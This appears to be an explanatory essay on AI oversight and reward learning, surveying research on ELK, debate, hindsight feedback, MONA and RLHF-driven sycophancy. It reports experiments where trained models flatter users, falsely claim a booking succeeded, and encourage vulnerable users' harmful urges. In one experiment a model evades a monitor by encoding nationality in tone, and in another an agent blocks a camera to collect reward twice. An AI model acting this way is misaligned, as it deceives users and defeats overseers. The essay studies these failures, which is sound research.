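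The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, later offered prizes for new ideas. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers are hard to predict, or if they change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator doesn't need that state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers for picking one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers are then unpredictable and sensitive to the state, but still not truthful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) tries to read the information from a model's internal activations rather than from its answers. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described ELK as unsolved.

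### Critiques

The worst case in ELK involves facts that can't be explained to people with reasonable effort. Many failures are simpler, and a judge misses them only because nobody has pointed them out. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't reliably check unaided. Perhaps the simplest method is to have an AI system write a critique of an answer for the judge to read before giving a verdict. The man with the lamp would never have thought to look for an earth wire, but if a critique mentioned it, he could compare the instructions with a wiring diagram in a minute.

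*FindTheFlaws* (2025) presents a dataset for testing this kind of help, made up of answers in which the errors are already marked. It cites an early experiment in which people who consulted a model did better than the people or the model alone. It also argues that much research on oversight has used school maths problems or artificial tasks, which are unlike the difficult work that will need supervision.

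Results are less encouraging when people check realistic answers. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups received long answers from GPT-4 and could do research online to verify them. One group also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The paper concludes that it isn't easy to meaningfully help judges who already have an AI system's answer and know that it is usually but not always right. Someone judging a capable system during training is in the same position.

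Critiques can backfire under strong optimisation if some of them are wrong. Take the judge who is right 82% of the time, who approves correct answers with probability 0.90 and convincing errors with probability 0.98. Suppose that a critic exposes four-fifths of the convincing errors, which the judge then almost always rejects, but consistently misses the rest. The critic also raises a false objection to correct answers one time in five, at random, and the judge believes half of these objections. The judge now approves correct answers with probability

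0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81,

but still approves the errors that the critic misses with probability 0.98. Their lead over correct answers has grown from 0.08 to 0.17.

| Penalty | Correct after training, no critic | Correct after training, with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 97% | 98% |
| β = 0.02 | 58% | 7% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what critiques depend on. Flaws have to be easier to confirm than to find, and the critic has to raise few false alarms that the judge believes. The critic also has to miss few flaws, and the more optimisation there is, the rarer those missed flaws have to be. Training a critic on whether people find its objections convincing doesn't guarantee any of this, because its reward is then also a person's judgement.

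### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't depend on the honesty of a single critic. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. On the history of supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might have to say whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two answers,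 in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate, and each person read only one debate.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer. There were 507 human decisions across all the experiments, including some in which several people judged together and the researchers combined their answers by a weighted vote.

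| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People voting | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

For people judging alone, the improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy was low. The exact percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing between the two answers would get 46 right on average, so the group started out below chance. The 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. Because that range includes 50%, the experiment doesn't establish that people did better than chance after the debate.

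The AI judges gained less because they had less room to improve, but this can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and even after it the model was right more often than the people were. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found AI judges more accurate than people. With debate, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding people. Debate improved human judgements more than a single adviser did, but the people who gained most already held mainstream beliefs. Debate is most valuable as a remedy when it corrects people who start out wrong, so Carro and colleagues' balanced groups are the better test.

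Debate also requires the debaters to know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The truth also has to be more persuasive than the alternative, which isn't guaranteed. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with a wrong answer corrected it, even when the minority with the right answer was more confident. The pattern reversed when the panel members were more diverse.

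This experiment did not train the debaters on the judges' decisions, so the results are little evidence of what happens under optimisation pressure. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that did involve training. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to train debaters on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after training with debate than after standard training on AI feedback.

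*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers. Its title says that debate helps, but its review of earlier work includes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but it declined along with the other three.

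### Feedback after the consequences

A developer can wait to ask for the verdict until the judge has seen how things turned out, instead of helping the judge predict it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares immediate and delayed feedback using a shopping chatbot. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can see the table of features, so the customer has to ask. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer leaves happy and gives the chatbot a good rating, then discovers at home that the claim was false.

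Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for the sake of training would be unethical. In hindsight simulation, a language model instead simulates what happens after the customer decides what to buy, and the judge sees this outcome before giving a verdict. The simulation starts from the purchase and doesn't use what the chatbot said about it, so exaggerating a product's merits doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

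The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice, using a large language model as both customer and judge. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of the purchases. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with hindsight. People rated the service out of five before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers scored true success as 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable.

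| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True success | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a developer who relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. But on average, people who used the first one would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot also misled the language model that supplied the training feedback, which rated it favourably, as the people did.

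In the simple shopping task, people chose questions from a short menu, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and one fact about the product decided whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A simulator can also become a new proxy. Although the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome of a purchase, they affect which item the customer buys, so if the simulator overrates a certain brand, training will favour a chatbot that recommends it.

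Hindsight helps only if the consequences reveal what the judge missed, and do so soon enough to be useful. Someone who buys a television believing it has 8K resolution will notice fairly quickly that it doesn't. In the CUDA installation, the judge will later find that CUDA is missing, but could already have inferred that from the silent log. The judge still won't know whether the assistant stopped early or hid a failure, unless a failed attempt caused damage that shows up in use. The owner of the vault may keep a good enough fake for life and never have reason to change the verdict.

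## When the system can change the judge

Training didn't change the judges of the robot hand, who would have misread a flat picture whatever the system had done before. But a system that deals with the same person repeatedly can also change how that person judges. Flattery can make someone a more generous judge, persuasion can give them a false belief, and the system may even change what they want. People who come to depend on a system may also stop consulting the friends or books that would have exposed its mistakes.

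The judge's state of mind, θ, is everything about the judge that affects a verdict, such as beliefs, trust, mood and preferences. The verdict on an answer a is J(a, θ). A system exploits an existing error when it gives an answer that the judge overrates in their current state. It creates a new error when it moves θ to a state in which the judge overrates answers they used to rate correctly. Changing θ isn't a fault in itself, since good teachers do it too.

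### A gain that takes two sessions

Suppose a novelist shows an AI assistant one chapter in each of two sessions and marks its help out of ten. At the start, her marks are always right. In the first session, the assistant can either give useful comments, worth 7, or spend most of the time telling her that she has a rare gift and that her friends criticise her out of envy. If it flatters her, she gets few comments and correctly marks the session 4, but she comes to believe some of the flattery. In the second session, the assistant gives comments worth 6, whichever it did in the first.

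| First session | First mark | Second mark | Total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful comments | 7 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Flattery | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

Training on each session's mark separately favours useful comments, by 7 to 4, but training on the total favours flattery. The only error is the 4 points that the novelist adds in the second session because of what happened in the first.

If the second mark counts for only a fraction γ of its value, flattery wins when

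4 + 10γ > 7 + 6γ,

so γ has to be above 0.75. If she stays this generous in every later session, 0.43 is enough. As with the robot hand, this doesn't require any aim on the assistant's part. Flattery only has to turn up in some of the attempts.

### Rigging the lesson

When a developer keeps collecting verdicts, the system learns what to pursue while already pursuing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when such a system can interfere with its own learning. In their main example, a child can ask only one parent for career advice and takes up whichever career that parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. How much the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

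| What the parents would say | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | uninfluenceable |
| Each picks a career at random, independently | 50% banker | 50% banker | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 100% banker | 0% banker | riggable |

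A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only reveals something that was already settled. If the parents agree, the career is settled before the child speaks, and asking either parent reveals it. A process is unriggable if the learner's actions don't change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as with the parents who pick at random. When they happen to disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks, but the child can't tell in advance which choice leads to banking.

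Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. The chance of ending up with a reward for white's victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But a program that swaps the rewards is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

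Riggable processes are worse, because a learner may accept a sure loss to steer them. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, a child who expects her to say "banker" will still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for medicine. Yet asking her wastes a point whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

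They also trained agents in a small grid world with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went directly to the money. It credited itself with 4.9 points, but earned −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

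The novelist would give the second session a 6 before the flattery and a 10 after it, so the assistant's behaviour determines which mark it receives. Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual verdict, which here would be the mark she would have given if the assistant had never spoken to her. Flattery could still change her judgement, but it would no longer increase the assistant's reward. The difficulty is working out what mark she would have given.

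Their definitions apply to a learner that knows how its actions affect the reward it learns, and we can't assume that a language model in training knows this. A policy can't rig a round of training in which the reward model is frozen. But they expect any process that people can modify while it runs to be "almost certainly" riggable. This complicates the repair that worked for Pong, because a system can influence its own reward when the fresh verdicts come from people who have been using it.

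### Which version of the person counts

If flattery has given the novelist a false belief about her friends, the verdict she would give with better information is still a usable standard. Success is harder to define when the system has changed her preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, and compare eight ways to decide which one an AI system should serve.

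In their central example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects at first, so he scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he came to like it, while the converted Bob would want the system to show it every time.

| Preferences that count | Difficulty |
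|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converting Bob pays if the system optimises over three steps or more |
| Those the person has at the end | Converting Bob pays even over a single step, because only the converted Bob is asked |
| Those the person had at the start | The person can't change their mind, and the system may still change them |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people to improve on them |
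| Those at each moment, with the system forbidden to alter how they develop | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Those at each moment, with each step optimised separately | Influence that works immediately still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version singled out as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

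A system that serves a person's original preferences may still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and rates every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

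A system that optimises each step separately can still influence the person judging it. A user may click on a misleading headline now and trust the site less afterwards. A recommender optimised only for the next click will keep showing such headlines, while one optimised over a longer period can learn to avoid them.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to serving the preferences a person has at the end, since people compare answers after reading them. Delayed feedback may be even closer to serving those final preferences. It helped the television buyers because they learned a fact and still wanted an 8K screen. A person whose wishes had changed along with the purchase might approve of it in hindsight because of that change.

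Facts can reduce some of the eight difficulties. If the conspiracy theories are false, a better-informed Bob would presumably side with his original self. More information wouldn't settle Derek's case, because he knew from the start that poetry might make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome influence if the story behind them is different, so we can't identify the right version of a person from the mathematics alone. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

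### Models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make responses rated thumbs-up more likely and those rated thumbs-down less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

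| The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | claim that it made the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
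| reveals a political opinion while asking a question | agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the political conversations, the model exploited the simulated users' existing liking for agreement. Claiming a booking that never happened is like discarding the error messages in the CUDA example. The advice on smoking comes closest to changing the judge, because it affects what users do, and their experience of doing it affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. The researchers set up this environment so that users enjoyed the harmful choice, and they call it unrealistic.

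Most people who tell a therapist about a craving for drugs probably don't want encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward it. Each user came with a short description, which presented those who would reward harmful encouragement as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't explicitly call anyone gullible.

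A small share gives little protection because a model that can tell the two groups apart doesn't have to compromise between them. If r₁ is the average reward from vulnerable users and r₂ the average from the others, the overall average is

0.02 r₁ + 0.98 r₂,

and the model can raise r₁ without lowering r₂. The 2% mainly determines how many examples training has to learn from. It also makes the behaviour hard to find. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model in the 2% case. Paid raters are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it.

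The researchers tried two fixes. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Having another AI system remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though not reliably. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model then learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, and the filter was more likely to let such remarks through.

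When the researchers had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as proof of an intention to manipulate.

No real people took part in the training. The simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement because their instructions led them to, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, which left little time for trust or dependence to grow. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, the researchers found no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that models learn to exploit particular users than that they learn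 to change users over time.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Whether a system could change a real judge depends partly on how well it can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The results below give the shift in points on that scale, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

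| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed.

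This suggests that the AI won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words a reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 under the speed limit. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

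The influence extended to money in another experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. But a developer who collects a verdict at the end of each conversation would still collect it when the effect is strongest.

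The researchers told these models to persuade people, so the experiments measure ability and don't show whether a model trained on approval would use it without being asked. The conversations were also about public policy and charity. Getting someone to overrate help they have just received may be harder, since they often have direct experience of it, or easier, since few people hold strong views about an AI system's work. Persuasion also doesn't always mislead people, since someone who changes their mind after hearing twenty accurate claims may judge better than before.

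Given the findings about accuracy, a developer who rewarded a model for how much people felt they had learned would probably reward false claims about as much as true ones. This training would encourage the model to make more claims but do little to encourage checking them, even if nobody had asked it to persuade.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Training on each session separately removed the reward for flattering the novelist, but doing so everywhere could also discourage the many useful actions whose benefits come later. For example, the assistant could spend the first session asking about the plot. She would mark this only 5 because it produces no comments on the chapter, so training on single sessions would discourage it.

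Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose adding the judge's own forecast. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected rewards later.

MONA replaces the later rewards with the judge's estimate of how useful the action will be:

reward now + judge's approval of the action's expected effects.

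If the novelist can see why the questions will help, she might add 3 points for their future benefit, raising their score from 5 to 8, above the 7 for useful comments. The flattery still gets 4, unless she thinks it will help her too. The assistant then learns long-term plans whose steps make sense to her, and has no incentive to change her in ways that would raise its later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a system trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not any later ones.

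The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both the same feedback. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and the second on whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model wrote valid but very simple tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones.

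In another, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers made the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to get round the monitor by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, then using the difference in tone to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance. In a simple grid world, an agent given ordinary training with a long enough horizon learned to block a camera and collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

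The judge's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate, but approval has to depend on it rather than on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval of a loan summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made from it, the hidden signals came back. Rewarding results gives the system a reason to influence whatever happens between its action and the verdict. Farquhar and colleagues criticise the delayed feedback that helped the television buyers for this reason. Delayed feedback is still useful when the judge can't foresee the outcome, but judging in advance protects a judge whom the system could manipulate before the verdict. A chatbot can't easily change a television's resolution after the sale, so hindsight seems fairly safe there, though less so if the chatbot keeps advising the customer until the rating is due.

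MONA does not prevent tricks that succeed in a single step. A model can still win approval by agreeing with the user, or by convincing the judge that a bad action will have good results. MONA would not prevent most of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, since the political and therapy conversations lasted only one turn. It might help with the advice on smoking, where the higher ratings came later. Developers can shorten the steps so that the judge has less to check at a time, but this gives the system less room to plan for itself.

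MONA can also make a system less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A judge asked to approve it in advance would probably have marked it down, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss only where mistakes could be severe and nobody can check the results reliably. Go is not such a case, because the rules settle who won even if nobody understands the winning move. In 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

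## Evidence from language models trained on approval

Williams and colleagues trained their models on simulated users. Evidence about real people is harder to collect because researchers have to establish how good each answer was as well as what people thought of it. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic assistant agrees. If judges tend to approve of such answers, RLHF will produce more of them.

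### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. They described each pair by 23 features, including truthfulness and how well an answer matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose an answer when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs and telling the truth each raised it somewhat.

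These two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, so estimates averaged over the whole dataset can't show which one prevails in those cases.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these cases. They had an AI grader classify users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The grader agreed with most human labellers on about 92% of 299 test examples. For three sets of human comparisons, the researchers calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

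| Comparisons from | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. Some of this preference is harmless, since an assistant should agree with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

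The results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, a website where people type their own requests, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Of the groups in the table, voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claims were invalid. They also favoured it about twice as strongly when stakes were high (16.3 points) as when stakes were low (7.8). In Anthropic's dataset, the preference fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes.

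One explanation is that Arena voters are judging answers to their own messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people reward agreement more then, because they are likely to share any misconception in the message. The Arena figures fit the conjecture but don't test it, since the three datasets also differ in their instructions, participants and answers. In addition, an AI grader decided which moral claims were invalid, and people could reasonably dispute some of its decisions.

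### How training magnifies a small preference

A preference of a few points in the data can change a model by much more than a few points. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose that every answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Let p be the share of agreeing answers at the start. As in the example of the 82% judge, training with a KL penalty weights each answer by exp(M/β). Write a for the average weight of the agreeing answers and c for the average weight of the corrections. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

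p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × c),

which is larger than p exactly when a is larger than c.

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so comparing the average scores can be misleading. Suppose that every correction scores 2. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 1, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 4. Agreeing answers then average only 1.3. If half of the answers agree at the start, training has these effects:

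| Penalty | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 45% |
| β = 1 | 52% |
| β = 0.5 | 85% |

Mild training makes this model less sycophantic, but stronger training on the same scores makes it much more sycophantic. A developer who tested it only after mild training would see an improvement.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when a model already corrects the user almost every time, because there is so little agreement to amplify. This protection holds only while optimisation is fairly weak. With the 82% judge, convincing errors grew from 0.8% to 97.5% of answers.

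The researchers also ask what kind of bias in the judges makes a reward model favour agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction matter here. For each such pair, P is the chance that judges prefer the agreeing answer, and ln(P/(1 − P)) is zero if they have no preference. If judges' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections exactly when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) across these pairs is positive.

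Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Say that judges prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the remaining pair they prefer it only 5% of the time, perhaps because the belief is absurd. The average is

(0.9 × 0.20) − (0.1 × 2.94) = −0.11,

so corrections score higher on average. Weak optimisation will then reduce sycophancy, although strong optimisation may not.

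To test whether existing reward models favor answers that agree with a mistaken user, the researchers used prompts based on factual questions, in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

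On prompts where agreement scored higher, best-of-n sampling chose more sycophantic answers as n grew, and on the other prompts it chose fewer. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the corresponding model trained without it.

On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction. Where they favoured the mistake, the experiment doesn't show why. The judges may have liked agreement, which would be an error in J − V, or the reward model may not have recognised the right answer, an error in M − J. Telling these apart would require showing the same answers to the judges.

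Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

λ = β × ln(a/c),

or zero if a is no larger than c. In the example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.86 and half of the answers still agree after training. The researchers prove that this changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while preventing any increase in sycophancy.

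Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this exact correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction leaves in place any sycophancy the model started with. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by hint or selective framing, and some way to know that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its mistakes, so the detector becomes another proxy.

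### Advice that people rate highly

People now often ask AI systems for opinions on questions such as whether they treated a friend badly, and these opinions are harder to check than a fact like the capital of Australia. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how models answer such questions and how the answers affect people.

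Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the writer of each post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The voters were strangers who had heard only one side of the story, so the models may sometimes have been right. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions that users described, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on work without permission, and it is less plausible that they were right in those cases.

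The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had voted against the person asking, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. In each experiment, some people got sycophantic advice and others got franker advice. The table compares the two groups.

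| Experiment | Sycophantic advice made people feel more in the right by | and less willing to repair the relationship by |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these effects, so people were about as easily swayed when they knew the advice came from a machine.

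Participants also liked the sycophantic advice more. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, reports that people rated the quality of this advice about 9% higher in both. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the advice that left people less willing to apologise.

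The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. The live chats also had no independent judgement of who was at fault, so some people may have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, if the forum judged them correctly.

Delayed feedback may help less here than it did with the televisions, because someone who never apologises may lose a friend without connecting the loss to a chatbot's advice.

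More recent models still agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Adding a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised the rate, even if it was a different user's, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. AI systems that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic in everyday use than in tests with no earlier context.

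Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or AI oversight, which might avoid the human judges' biases. But an AI grader's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI system turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into marking criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting marks. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on criteria that played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

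### Thumbs and leaderboards

Developers also collect ratings from the public. OpenAI used feedback clicks from ChatGPT users for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts of deployed systems, including OpenAI's, in which worse behaviour is attributed to giving too much weight to short-term preferences. We would expect this from the experiments on advice, since people can click a thumbs-up as soon as they have read a flattering answer. But we can't tell from a single update how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

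Votes on Chatbot Arena serve as training data and determine a public ranking of models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies use such ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their products, and that crowdsourced feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each judgement.

A developer who trains a model on votes of this kind and then checks it on the leaderboard relies on the same judges twice. Given how Arena voters treat invalid moral claims, a model that learned to endorse bad moral reasoning would do better in training and might also rise on the leaderboard. The developer couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the model's answers had improved.

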